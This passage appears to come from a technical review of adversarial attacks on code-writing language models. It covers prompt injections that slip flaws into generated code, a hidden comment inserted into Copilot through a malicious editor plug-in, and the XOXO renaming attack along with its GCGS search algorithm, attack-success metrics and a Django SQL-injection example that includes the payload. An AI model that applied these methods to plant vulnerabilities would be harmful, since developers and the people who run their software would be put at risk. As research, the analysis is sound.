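Heibel and Lowd (2024), in *MaPPing Your Model*, added text to the prompt that told the model to include the flaw. The text was under 500 bytes long and usually gave an innocent reason. One version asked for a line that fixes the random seed, supposedly for debugging. A fixed seed makes a program's "random" numbers predictable, along with any secret keys it makes from them. The second version asked for lines that print details of the system. The third asked for a list that doubles in size each time the function runs, until the computer runs out of memory.

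GPT-4o included the flaw in at least 98% of its HumanEval programs in all three versions of the attack. Its programs passed the benchmark's tests 87.9% of the time without an attack, 88.3% with the fixed seed, 88.6% with the printed details and 80.9% with the growing list. The much smaller Llama 3 8B dropped from 53.5% to 32.1% with the growing list, because weaker models tended to mix up the extra lines with the solution. Stronger models were therefore better at adding the flaw while keeping the function correct. In a second experiment, with 16 security-sensitive tasks, every model wrote vulnerable code at least 75% of the time. Each model had one try per task, and the researchers didn't check whether the code worked.

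This is prompt injection, and its high success rates are not very surprising, because fixing a random seed is a normal request that the models had no reason to refuse. The harder part for an attacker is getting the text into the prompt, which the experiment assumes has already happened. Heibel and Lowd suggest that the text could arrive through a retrieved document or an external tool. They also concede that a code review would easily catch these particular flaws.

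Jenko, Mündler and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion*, used a hostile plug-in for the code editor Visual Studio Code. The plug-in modifies the installed copy of GitHub Copilot so that every request contains an extra comment just above the line the programmer wants to complete. The programmer never sees this comment, which is the same in every request and only five to ten tokens long. To find it, the researchers started with a pool of candidates, replaced random tokens, kept the comments that led to vulnerable code most often, and repeated. The resulting comments tend to mix words, code, emojis and foreign characters in a way that means little to a person. The search needs only the model's output, and for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, an OpenAI model, it cost at most $5.80 per type of vulnerability.

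The tests covered 16 types of vulnerability in five programming languages. The attack raised the share of vulnerable completions by about 50 percentage points, and from 22% to 73% for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. Comments optimised on two small open models raised GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's rate to 55% and 59%, so an attacker could do much of the work offline. GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Copilot wrote working code about as often as before, but this test was easy because the models only had to fill in one missing line of a finished program.

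A plug-in with this much access can already run any command on the programmer's computer, so its owner has more direct ways to do harm. An attacker would presumably target the completions because the flaw then ends up in software that other people run. Poisoning a model's training data can have the same effect, but it requires access to the training process.

### Renaming code elsewhere in the project

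The XOXO attack changes only names in code that the assistant gathers by itself. Renaming is a common way to test code models. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies that made semantics-preserving changes to code and checked whether a model's answer stayed the same. It lists code generation among the tasks that need more tests of this kind.

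Štorek and colleagues used renaming to make models write either programs that fail a test or working programs with a vulnerability. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, they caused test failures on 83.67% of the previously solved tasks, averaged over the models. On CWEval, their average success rate at producing working but vulnerable programs was 52.26%.

Their demonstration on GitHub Copilot, in which renaming `USE_RAW_QUERIES` to `RAW_QUERIES` led to an unsafe database query, is an example of the second goal. The victim is working on a website written with Django, a Python framework, and has to add a page that searches a database of questions for a given text. Anyone who knows Django can guess that this code will go into `views.py`, and Copilot automatically reads the whole file the programmer is working in. The attacker therefore renames the variable in that file and waits for the victim to ask Copilot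 for the search page.

With the old name, Copilot relied on Django to keep the visitor's text separate from the database command. The difference looks roughly like this (the details are invented):

```python
# safe: Django passes the text separately
Question.objects.filter(question_text=text)

# unsafe: the text becomes part of the command
Question.objects.raw(
    f"SELECT * FROM questions WHERE question_text = '{text}'")
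```

If a visitor types `x' OR '1'='1`, the first apostrophe ends the text early and the database treats the rest as part of the command. The condition is then true for every row, so the visitor receives the entire table. An ordinary search works, so the flaw could survive a quick test. But the code also breaks on a search for `O'Brien`, because the apostrophe makes the command invalid. A unit test with an apostrophe in its input would fail, and the program would then count as partly wrong as well as vulnerable.

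The researchers confirmed the effect on Copilot versions 1.239 to 1.243. Copilot never wrote the unsafe query when given the old name. GitHub fixed this case after the researchers reported it, but other names may still have a similar effect because the model itself is sensitive to names.

This is good evidence that the attack can work on a real product, but it is only one example, in an application the researchers chose. The old name already mentioned raw queries, which in Django are database commands the programmer writes by hand. An attacker would find less to exploit in a project that never mentions them.

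In the study's other security examples, the flaw is also a missing precaution. For example, after the researchers renamed one function in the context, GPT 4.1 stopped checking a visitor's text for line breaks before placing it in a web response's header, where a line break lets an attacker add their own headers. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that it is easier to make a model drop a check than to make it add something the task doesn't call for.

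### Why names matter to a model

Python's interpreter uses a name only to identify a value, so renaming it consistently doesn't change what the program does. But a language model has learned to predict code written by people, who choose names that describe what the code does. The function name in `def remove_lowercase(str1):` is therefore useful evidence about what should come next.

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested how much models rely on names by replacing them in existing programs and asking models to summarise the code. GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper program and explained the game's rules when the original names were present, but without them it described line by line how the program updates a grid and did not identify it as a game. GPT-4o also graded the summaries. On a set of programs with descriptive names, its own scores for summarising whole classes,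 which are larger units of code, fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. DeepSeek V3 had the smallest drop, from 87.7 to 76.7. The summaries barely changed for solutions to programming contests, where most variables have names of one or two letters.

The researchers then had models predict a program's output, which doesn't depend on the names in the code. Replacing the names still lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 76.1% on the programs with descriptive names, and from 85.4% to 71.2% on the contest solutions. Le and colleagues think familiar names help a model recall similar code from its training instead of working through the program. That is plausible, but one of their four renaming schemes used strings of characters that look almost identical, so a model could lose track of which variable is which without having memorised anything.

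This matters for tools that shorten prompts to save money. *Reducing Token Usage of State-in-Context Agents using Minification* (2026) describes a system that shortens the names of variables, functions and classes before asking a model to repair the code. According to the paper, losing descriptive names may impair the model's reasoning. The system puts a table of the original names at the top of the prompt.

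A wrong name in code can hurt a model's performance more than a meaningless one. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which misleading or shuffled names hurt small code models more than random strings did. The paper also tested Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model, on deobfuscation (turning deliberately unreadable code back into readable code). When the code contained wrong but plausible names, the model kept them in its reconstruction.

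These experiments are about reading code, whereas XOXO changes names in one function to affect how a model writes another. The meaning of a name may explain some of its successes. `USE_RAW_QUERIES` sounds like a setting that could be on or off, while `RAW_QUERIES` may sound more like a description of how the project does things. But meaning can hardly explain why renaming `results` to `adapter_mode`, in a function that writes temporary files, made GPT 4.1 leave out a dot in a check on web addresses. It also doesn't explain the failure with `removeLowercase`, which means the same as `remove_lowercase`. In such cases, a near tie between two possible next tokens is a likelier cause.

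## How does a search find a harmless-looking renaming that works?

The search tries renamings one at a time and runs the program that the model writes in response to each. It stops when a program fails a test. If no single renaming causes a failure, it combines several, starting with those for which the model's confidence in its output was lowest. Štorek and colleagues call this algorithm Greedy Cayley Graph Search, or GCGS.

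Trying every possible renaming would take far too long, because each attempt requires a query, or call to the model. If the context contains 12 names and the attacker has a list of 10,000 possible replacements (both numbers are invented), there are 120,000 ways to rename one thing and about 6.6 billion ways to rename two at once.

### A tree of renamings

The search combines single renamings, such as replacing every `foo` in the context with `bar`. Štorek and colleagues call the set of these changes $G$. Each change $g$ has an inverse, $g^{-1}$, which turns every `bar` back into `foo`. The composition $g_2 \cdot g_1$ means making change $g_1$ first and then $g_2$. The set could include other semantics-preserving changes, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, but the researchers renamed only functions, parameters, variables and class members, because renaming offers many more possibilities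 and let them control the size of each change.

The sequences of such changes form a free group, which means that a change cancels out only when it is next to its own inverse. A Cayley graph is a drawing of a group, with a point for each sequence and a line between any two points that are one step apart. For a free group, this graph is a tree with the original code at its root, and its branches never rejoin. With four renamings and their inverses, there are eight possible first steps. Each later step has seven options that don't undo the previous one, so the tree has 56 points two steps from the root and 392 points three steps from it.

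The tree is slightly misleading because it has separate points for renaming `price` then `tax` and for renaming them in the opposite order, though both give the same text. The inverses also matter less than the theory suggests. The paper says they let the search undo an earlier step, but the implementation can't do this because it never adds a renaming if either of its names already appears in the combination. In practice, a combination is just a list of old names with their replacements.

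### Confidence as a guide

To decide which renamings are promising, GCGS uses the model's confidence in its own output. If the prompt contains the code $c$ and the model responds with a program of $n$ tokens, the confidence is

$$\alpha(c) = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n}{n}.$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability the model assigned to the first token, $p_2$ to the second, and so on, each time given the prompt and the tokens already written. The formula averages the logarithms of these probabilities. The result is zero if every token had probability 1, and negative otherwise. For an output of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.99, the confidence is about −0.27, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.76 per token.

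Dividing by the length keeps long programs from looking uncertain just because they are long. If each token has a probability of 99%, a hundred tokens have a joint probability of 37%, and three hundred have 5%. An earlier version of the paper by Štorek and colleagues used the plain sum, which has this problem.

The researchers chose confidence because earlier studies had found that correct answers tend to come with higher confidence. There is also reason to expect a link because near ties between two possible tokens lower the confidence, and a small change to the prompt can reverse them.

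But the average covers every token in the program, including those that don't affect its logic. Splitting probability between `result` and `output` as the name of a list lowers the confidence just as much as splitting it the same way between `<` and `<=`. The model may also switch to a wrong program and assign it a high probability, which raises the confidence. The earlier version of the paper argued that such aggregate measures don't directly reflect the quality of a program and called them "unreliable signals for guiding attacks", although it used one of them.

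### Do two renamings lower confidence more than one?

GCGS assumes that renamings which lower the confidence separately will lower it further together. The paper calls this property monotonicity. For two such changes $g_i$ and $g_j$ to a piece of code $C$, it states that

$$\min\big(\alpha(g_i(C)),\ \alpha(g_j(C))\big) \ \ge\ \alpha(g_i \cdot g_j(C)).$$

The left side is the lower of the two confidences after one change, and the right side is the confidence after both.

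To test this, Štorek and colleagues sampled pairs of changes that each lowered a model's confidence on the same piece of code. They then used a one-tailed t-test to check whether the average of one side of the inequality was lower than the other by more than chance would explain. The p-values were below 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ on two code-generation datasets and the open models in the study. If combining changes had no further effect on average, a difference this large would occur by chance less than about once in six billion tries.

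This is strong evidence of a tendency, but a tiny p-value can come from a tiny effect if there are enough pairs. Suppose the second renaming lowers the confidence by 0.001 on average, and the results for individual pairs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01. About 4,000 pairs would then be enough to produce a p-value this small, even though the confidence would fall in only 54% of them. (These numbers are invented and say nothing about the size of the real effect.)

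So the paper's inequality is too strong as written. For any particular program, adding a second renaming may raise the confidence again. The test covered only pairs of changes, while the search may combine more than two. It also measured only confidence, and a combination that lowers confidence a lot may still leave the program correct.

### The two phases

The first phase, which the paper calls shallow exploration, takes a random sample of single renamings. The search applies each one to the original context, asks the model for a program and tests the result. If the program fails, the search ends. Otherwise it records the confidence and tries the next renaming in the sample.

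The second phase, deep greedy composition, sorts the recorded renamings from lowest to highest confidence and adds them to the context one at a time in that order. It skips any renaming that conflicts with an earlier one, such as one that renames the same variable. After each addition, the search generates a new program with the model and tests it.

"Greedy" means that the search always takes the next renaming on the sorted list and never reconsiders earlier ones. This keeps the second phase short, since each name in the context can change only once. But two renamings might do nothing separately and break the program together. Both would then be far down the list, and the search might never try them without many other changes as well.

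If the second phase also fails, the search returns to the first with a new random sample and repeats both phases until it succeeds or runs out of queries. It keeps the confidences recorded in earlier rounds, so each new combination can use the best renamings found so far.

The second phase contributes more against some models than others. Successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B on MBPP+ changed 1.11 names on average, so at most 11% of them can have needed more than one. Successful attacks on GPT 4.1 on the same benchmark changed an average of 3.48 names, in about eight places.

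### A worked example

Suppose a model has to write a function that finds the median of a list, and the context contains this function:

```python
def mean_price(prices):
    total = 0
    for p in prices:
        total += p
    return total / len(prices)
```

With these names, the model's program passes every test. The search samples four renamings (these and the confidence values are invented):

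| Renaming | Confidence | Program |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.040 | Passes |
| `total` → `cursor` | −0.071 | Passes |
| `total` → `buffer` | −0.064 | Passes |
| `prices` → `entries` | −0.052 | Passes |
| `mean_price` → `load_page` | −0.036 | Passes |

No single renaming works, so the second phase begins with the lowest confidence, which belongs to `cursor`. Next on the list is `buffer`, but it would rename `total` a second time, so the search skips it and adds `entries`, then `load_page`:

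| Renamings in place | Confidence | Program |
|---|---|---|
| `cursor` | −0.071 | Passes |
| `cursor`, `entries` | −0.083 | Passes |
| `cursor`, `entries`, `load_page` | −0.079 | Fails one test |

The first two renamings behave as the inequality predicts, because −0.083 is lower than both −0.071 and −0.052. The third raises the confidence a little, as it did when the search tried it separately, and the program fails anyway. The search ends here, with this context:

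```python
def load_page(entries):
    cursor = 0
    for p in entries:
        cursor += p
    return cursor / len(entries)
```

The function still computes an average, so all its own tests pass. The fault is in the median function, which the attacker never touched.

### When a provider hides the probabilities

The second phase needs the probability of each token. Anthropic's interface for Claude did not provide these probabilities, so Štorek and colleagues could run only the first phase on Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2. They call this unguided search. It tries random single renamings without using the model's confidence, so every successful attack on Claude changed exactly one name.

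OpenAI did provide the probabilities for GPT 4.1, but the researchers ran only the guided version on it because of the cost, so the two commercial models are hard to compare fairly. They ran both versions on the six open models, where guidance usually raised the success rate by a few percentage points. Hiding the probabilities is a weak defence, since unguided search still succeeded on most of the tasks that Claude had solved.

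### Why the search doesn't aim for subtle bugs

In the published pseudocode, the search stops as soon as the model's output differs from the original. For a classifier, which gives code a label, a different label is a wrong one. But a code-writing model can produce a different program that is just as correct, so on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ the search stops only when a program fails a test.

The search ends when the model writes a wrong program, whether that program mishandles one rare input or crashes every time. Štorek and colleagues found the partly wrong programs afterwards, by going through the test results of successful attacks. Because the search did not select for these programs, their number shows how models tend to go wrong when a search disturbs them, but not how many a more selective search might have found.

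The stopping rule was stricter on CWEval, because the program had to be vulnerable and still work. The average attack there took about 2,900 to 5,900 queries, depending on the model and the version of the search, compared with 20 to 501 on HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

### Earlier searches on code classifiers

Most earlier searches of this kind attacked classifiers, such as models that judge whether a C function contains a vulnerability. For a classifier, the confidence is the probability of the correct label. With two labels, the model's answer flips once this probability falls below one half. The search can therefore measure how much further the probability must fall, which it can't do for a code-writing model because there is no such threshold.

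The Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM) searches mostly at random. It picks a variable and a random replacement name from a large fixed list, then uses the model's answer and confidence to decide whether to keep the change.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, introduced ALERT, which first works out which variables matter most. It hides each occurrence of a variable in turn and measures how much the probability of the correct label $y$ drops:

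$$\text{importance}(v) = \sum_{i} \big( M(c)[y] - M(c_{-i})[y] \big)$$

The sum runs over every place where the variable $v$ occurs, $M(c)[y]$ is the probability of the correct label for the original code, and $c_{-i}$ is the code with the name at place $i$ hidden. ALERT starts with the most important variable, tries each candidate name and keeps the one that lowers the probability most, then moves to the next variable. This greedy search can get stuck, because the best name for the first variable may not belong to the best combination of names. When the greedy search fails, ALERT switches to a genetic algorithm, which keeps a collection of combinations, swaps parts between them, makes random changes and discards the weakest results. On the model CodeBERT, this second stage raised the average success rate from 34.30% to 39.06%.

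Both methods must query the classifier to learn anything about a name. *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes RNNS, a method for predicting which names will work. RNNS uses a separate model to turn every name into a vector (a list of numbers), so that related names lie close together. When a new name lowers the classifier's confidence further than the last one did, RNNS combines the direction from the old vector to the new one with earlier directions. It then moves from the current name's vector in the combined direction and tests the 60 suitable names nearest to the point it reaches.

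GCGS differs from these methods in measuring each renaming separately on the original code before combining any. Štorek and colleagues compared all four on classifiers. These are the results for CodeBERT on two tasks, finding defects in C functions and recognising whether two pieces of code do the same thing ("clones"):

| Method | Defects: success rate | Defects: queries | Clones: success rate | Clones: queries |
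|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 56.48% | 742 | 26.10% | 1,000 |
| ALERT | 62.35% | 732 | 19.32% | 2,125 |
| RNNS | 73.97% | 479 | 42.87% | 1,036 |
| GCGS | 93.18% | 259 | 72.27% | 1,032 |

GCGS clearly had the highest success rate, and it also ranked first on the two other classifiers in the comparison. A simpler method, WIR-Random, needed only 145 queries for the defect task but succeeded just 64.82% of the time.

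Some of GCGS's advantage may come from having more names to choose from. ALERT considers at most 30 candidates for each occurrence of a variable, and RNNS accepts only names that resemble the original and have a similar length. GCGS has neither restriction. Zhang and colleagues themselves argued that a small and uniform set of candidates limits how often an attack can succeed.

Štorek and colleagues also tried a version of GCGS with a warm-up, which uses other code samples to learn which replacement names tend to lower a classifier's confidence. On the defect task with another classifier, CodeT5+, the warm-up cut the average number of queries per attack from 177 to 46. Learning the names took about 1.7 million queries, so the warm-up would reduce the total number of queries only over many attacks. The drop in queries per attack suggests that some names lower a model's confidence across many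 different programs.

These results don't show that GCGS would beat the older methods at attacking models that write code. For code generation, the researchers compared GCGS only with its own first phase. According to the earlier version of the paper, the older methods would be too slow there because each attempt requires the model to generate a whole program instead of one label.

### Do the new names look harmless?

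For the code-writing tasks, GCGS takes its replacement names from CodeSearchNet, a large collection of real code, but it doesn't check whether they make sense in their new place. In one successful attack on Claude, `get_url_for_query`, a function that builds a web address, became `collection_measures`. In another attack, on CodeQwen 1.5, `dir_path`, a parameter that holds a folder's path, became `howPlotAsk`.

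Occasionally a random name has an obvious meaning. In the earlier version of the paper, the search renamed the parameter `results` to `get_md5_file_hash` in a function that writes a temporary file. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B then had to write a function that hashes a certificate securely. It had used SHA-256, a sound choice, with the original context, but after the renaming it used MD5, which is no longer secure. A reviewer would probably wonder why a parameter containing text to write to a file was named like a hashing function.

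ALERT was designed to avoid unnatural names. It uses a language model to suggest words that fit the surrounding code, then keeps those closest in meaning to the original. In one C function, ALERT renamed `buffer` to `queue`, while MHM renamed it to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. Yang and colleagues asked four experienced programmers to rate how natural such replacements looked on a scale from 1 to 5. ALERT's names averaged close to 4 and MHM's about 2. Yang and colleagues also cite a finding that 21.7% of proposed changes to the Eclipse and Mozilla projects were rejected for bad names or breaches of coding conventions.

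The evidence that GCGS's changes look natural is weaker. Štorek and colleagues counted the changed names and calculated CodeBLEU, which scores the similarity of two pieces of code from 0 to 100. The average scores on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ were between 94.7 and 99.1. But CodeBLEU compares text, structure and data flow, so changing one name in a long piece of code lowers the score only slightly, however odd the new name is. For example, `howPlotAsk` would look odd in most projects, unlike `RAW_QUERIES`, the name in the GitHub Copilot demonstration.

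## How is the success of an attack counted?

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tasks solved before the attack for which the attack obtains a failing program. If a model solves the set of tasks $S$ with the original prompts, and the attack breaks a subset $B$ of them, then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|B|}{|S|}.$$

Štorek and colleagues report that GPT 4.1 had a pass@1 of 80.49% on HumanEval+ and that their attack had an ASR of 81.82%. The counts below are a calculation from those two percentages:

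| | Calculation | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved before the attack | 80.49% of 164 | 132 |
| Broken by the attack | 81.82% of 132 | 108 |
| Still solved | 132 − 108 | 24 |

The 24 survivors are 14.6% of the benchmark, so pass@1 fell by about 66 percentage points, which is less than the ASR.

Each model has its own set $S$, so comparisons between models are less direct than they look. Llama 3.1 8B solved only 50.61% of HumanEval+, or 83 tasks, and these were presumably the easier ones. GPT 4.1's ASR is computed over about 50 more tasks, many of which may have been near the limit of what it could do.

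For vulnerabilities, Štorek and colleagues start from tasks on which the model's program passes both the functional and the security tests. The attack succeeds only if the new program still works but is no longer secure. A program that is too badly broken therefore counts as a success for one kind of attack and a failure for the other:

| Functional tests | Security tests | Attack aiming for a bug | Attack aiming for a vulnerability |
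|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | All pass | Fails | Fails |
| All pass | At least one fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| At least one fails | Any result | Succeeds | Fails |

The vulnerability rates are calculated from very few tasks. The models' starting scores on CWEval are all multiples of 4%, which is consistent with a set of 25 tasks. GPT 4.1's score of 48% would then mean that it solved 12 tasks, and an attack that broke one more of them would raise its ASR by about eight percentage points.

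### Other ways to score a model under attack

In ReCode, Wang and colleagues made $s$ random versions of each prompt and defined three scores. Robust Pass adapts the pass@k formula. For each of $N$ tasks, the model writes $n$ programs per version. If $r_i$ is the number of rounds, out of $n$, in which it solves task $i$ under all $s$ versions, then

$$\text{RP}_s@k = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\binom{n-r_i}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

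With one program per prompt, Robust Pass is simply the share of tasks that the model solves under every version. Robust Drop compares this share with the original score:

$$\text{RD}_s@k = \frac{\text{Pass@}k - \text{RP}_s@k}{\text{Pass@}k}$$

Robust Relative counts changes in both directions. With one program per prompt and $N$ tasks, it is

$$\text{RR}_s@1 = \frac{RC_s^{[-]} + RC_s^{[+]}}{N},$$

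where $RC_s^{[-]}$ is the number of solved tasks that the model fails under at least one version, and $RC_s^{[+]}$ is the number of unsolved tasks that it solves under at least one.

Hossen and Hei measured DegradePrompter, their method of adding misleading lines to a request, with a simpler formula. They compared pass@1 on the clean prompts, $C$, with pass@1 on the attacked ones, $A$:

$$\text{CDRA} = \frac{\text{pass@1}(C) - \text{pass@1}(A)}{\text{pass@1}(C)}$$

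CDRA stands for Correctness Degradation Rate under Attack. An invented example with five tasks and three altered versions of each prompt makes the differences easier to see:

| Task | Original | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| C | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| D | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| E | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

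The same 20 results give these scores:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original pass@1 | A, B, C and D out of five | 80% |
| Robust Pass | Only A passes every version | 20% |
| Robust Drop | (80 − 20) / 80 | 75% |
| Robust Relative | B, C and D lost, E gained, out of five | 80% |
| CDRA, version 1 only | (80 − 60) / 80 | 25% |
| CDRA, version 2 only | (80 − 80) / 80 | 0% |
| ASR, if an attacker can try all three versions | B, C and D out of the four solved | 75% |

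Version 2 breaks task B and repairs task E, so its degradation rate is zero. The rate can also be negative. Claude 3 Sonnet's was −0.7% on HumanEval with Hossen and Hei's general-purpose distractions, because its pass@1 rose slightly. An ASR can't be negative, since it doesn't count tasks that the attack fixes.

Robust Drop equals the ASR in this example, but the two can differ. If the model had solved task E under all three versions, Robust Pass would be 40% and Robust Drop would fall to 50%, while the ASR would stay at 75%.

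Wang and colleagues' results for altered docstrings on HumanEval show how much repairs can affect the count. CodeGen-16B solved 50 tasks with the original docstrings and 21 under every altered version, a Robust Drop of 58%. Its Robust Relative score was 35.37%, or 58 tasks. The drop from 50 to 21 accounts for 29 of these, and nearly all the other 29 were probably tasks that the model failed with the original docstring but solved with some altered one. Rewording seems to have helped about as many tasks as it hurt, at least when the model got many chances.

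The scores can also rank models in opposite orders. In the same test, CodeGen-16B had the best Robust Pass of the nine models, 12.8%, and the worst Robust Relative score. GPT-J, an older model, had the best Robust Relative score, 10.98%, but solved only 3.7% of the tasks under every version. A model that never solves anything would have a perfect Robust Relative score of zero, which is a good reason not to report it alone.

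### One failed test or eight hundred

None of these measures distinguishes a program that fails one test in 800 from one that fails all 800. Suppose two attacks each break 80 of the 100 tasks a model had solved. The first makes the model write programs that fail a single test, and the second makes it write programs that crash on every input. Both attacks have an ASR of 80%.

The share of tests passed does tell them apart. If the program for task $i$ passes $a_i$ of its $m_i$ tests, the average over $N$ tasks is

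$$\text{AvgPassRatio} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{a_i}{m_i}.$$

*Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* reports this average alongside pass@1. In the invented example, the average would be 99.9% after the attack that leaves subtle bugs and 20% after the attack that causes crashes.

An average still doesn't show how individual programs did. A score of 50% could mean that every program passed half its tests, or that half the programs passed every test and the rest passed none. To study partly wrong programs, it is better to take only the successful attacks and look at how the share of tests passed varies between programs.

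Štorek and colleagues use two thresholds. They call a wrong program "non-trivial" if it passes at least one test, and they separately count programs that pass more than 90%. The first threshold is very easy to meet. Raising it to 10% of tests would exclude some programs that pass a test by luck, but the function that always returned `True` would still qualify, since it passed two thirds. The 90% threshold comes closer to what most people would mean by a subtle bug.

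The percentage also depends on which problems are counted. In an earlier version of their paper, Štorek and colleagues report that DeepSeek Coder 6.7B wrote wrong programs that passed over 90% of the tests on 18.29% of HumanEval+ problems. That is 30 of all 164 problems, but the model had solved only 110 of them before the attack. The figure is therefore 27% of the problems that the attack could break.

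Another option is to count failed tests, as Štorek and colleagues did when they plotted the number of tasks with at most one failed test, at most two, and so on. This is easy to understand, but one failure is a different share of the tests on different benchmarks. It is about 0.13% of an average test suite on HumanEval+ and about 1% on MBPP+.

Crashes should be counted separately from wrong answers, because anyone can notice a crash, but noticing a wrong answer requires knowing the right one. Two programs that each fail 5% of their tests may cause very different problems for their users if one stops with an error message and the other returns a wrong number without warning. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), which tests how well models write formal conditions that a program's input and output must meet, reports an error rate alongside the average share of passing tests. It counts an output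 as an error if it is missing, malformed or unable to run.

### The effect of near-duplicate tests

The share of tests passed depends on which tests happen to be in the suite. The faulty `derivative` function from the first section is wrong on single-element lists and right on longer ones. Here is how it would score on three invented suites:

| Tests in the suite | Failed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|
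| 9 longer lists, 1 single-element list | 1 of 10 | 90% |
| 99 longer lists, 1 single-element list | 1 of 100 | 99% |
| 9 longer lists, 11 single-element lists | 11 of 20 | 45% |

Every row has the same program with the same bug. Adding tests with longer lists makes the bug look rarer, and adding single-element lists makes it look serious, although `[1]`, `[2]` and `[3]` all test the same thing. The result under the 90% threshold also depends on the mix of tests, as does the number of failed tests, which stays at one in the second row but rises to 11 in the third. The ASR doesn't change, because one failed test is enough for the attack to count as a success.

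HumanEval+ and MBPP+ probably contain many near-duplicate tests, since EvalPlus makes most of its inputs by mutating existing ones. HumanEval+ Mini catches most of the same wrong programs with about 2% of the tests. *MIST-RL* (2026) found similar redundancy in tests written by the model CodeRM-8B, which produced 20 for each HumanEval+ problem. It scored the tests by how many artificial bugs they detected. The best quarter of the tests, typically the first five, accounted for over 85% of the full suite's score. About 60% of the later checks were for parts of the program that earlier tests had already covered.

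One remedy is to calculate the share on a reduced suite like HumanEval+ Mini. Liu and colleagues point out that finding the smallest such suite is equivalent to the set covering problem, which is to choose as few sets as possible that together contain every item. Solving this exactly is slow for large suites, but a good approximation would be enough. The reduced suite would still not show how often users would encounter the bug, because that depends on the inputs they use. If the bug is also a vulnerability, an attacker can supply an input that triggers it every time.

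### What many tries do to a small risk

An attacker who can test many changes needs only one that works. If each change succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ changes succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With $q$ = 1% and $n$ = 145, this comes to about 77%. Even if a model withstands 99 out of 100 random changes, an attacker who tries 145 changes per task would therefore succeed on most tasks.

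The number of queries an attack uses shows roughly how much it costs and whether a provider's rate limits would slow it down. On HumanEval+, Štorek and colleagues' attacks averaged 145 queries against Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 and 150 against GPT 4.1.

Claude's results also allow a rough estimate of the risk from a single renaming. The search against Claude tried one random renaming at a time and had an ASR of 92%. If the average query count includes the failed attacks, then 100 attacks used about 14,500 queries and succeeded 92 times. That is about one success for every 158 renamings, or 0.6%. This probably understates the risk for a typical task, because the search stops early on tasks where renaming easily causes a failure and spends most of its queries on tasks where it rarely does. Even so, a programmer who renames one variable for ordinary reasons faces a risk closer to 0.6% than to the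 92% success rate of a deliberate search.

The formula assumes that every task is equally fragile, which is unlikely. Suppose half the tasks break under 2% of renamings and the other half never break. The average risk per renaming is still 1%, but 145 tries would break only about 47% of the tasks. Two models with the same average risk can therefore have quite different ASRs.

ReCode's scores have the same property, since a model must solve a task under all $s$ versions of its prompt to get credit. If each altered prompt has an independent 10% chance of causing a failure, a model keeps 90% of its solved tasks with one version, 59% with five and about 0.5% with 50. When Wang and colleagues raised $s$ from one to ten, the measured drops in score grew, especially for changes to docstrings and syntax. They recommend five versions to balance the strength of the test against the computation it requires.

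Repeated tries are a more serious problem when the model chooses its tokens at random. In a separate experiment, Štorek and colleagues attacked Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B at temperature 1.0 instead of zero. The ASR on HumanEval+ rose to 99.56%, with an average of only 70 queries. But at that temperature, a model sometimes writes a wrong program even when the prompt is unchanged. If, hypothetically, it were right 95% of the time on some task, sending the original prompt 70 times would have a 97% chance of producing at least one wrong program. Some of the attack's "successes" may therefore be chance errors. A fair comparison would repeat the original prompt as many times as the attack queries the model.

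Researchers can also check a successful attack by running it again. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) recommends running each attack many times against the same model and recording how often it works, instead of a single yes or no. This rate matters to an attacker who plants a renaming in a shared project, because the victim's assistant will generate its own program from the altered context. The main results of Štorek and colleagues, at temperature 0, are easier to interpret than their results at temperature 1.0 because the output hardly varies between runs.

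ASRs from different studies are therefore risky to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many claims about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on rates that measure different things. Their main example is jailbreaking, getting a model to produce output that its developer has forbidden, but the problem applies equally to code. DeceptPrompt gave each model five chances per task, while a search for a vulnerability using renamings took thousands of queries on average. A difference between two such rates may reflect the number of tries more than the attacks themselves.

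### CodeBLEU and whether a renaming looks natural

An attack that succeeds on paper is of little use if a reviewer rejects the renaming. These are the figures that Štorek and colleagues give for the naturalness of their changes, for the two commercial models:

| Model | Benchmark | Names changed | Places changed | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | HumanEval+ | 1.00 | 2.86 | 98.50 |
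| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | MBPP+ | 1.00 | 1.82 | 98.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | CWEval | 1.00 | 1.75 | 99.37 |
| GPT 4.1 | HumanEval+ | 2.30 | 6.11 | 97.52 |
| GPT 4.1 | MBPP+ | 3.48 | 8.13 | 94.72 |
| GPT 4.1 | CWEval | 1.00 | 1.17 | 99.66 |

Štorek and colleagues describe the CodeBLEU scores as "consistently above 96", which is not quite right for GPT 4.1 on MBPP+. The changes are small, but because of how CodeBLEU is calculated, it is a poor measure of whether they look strange.

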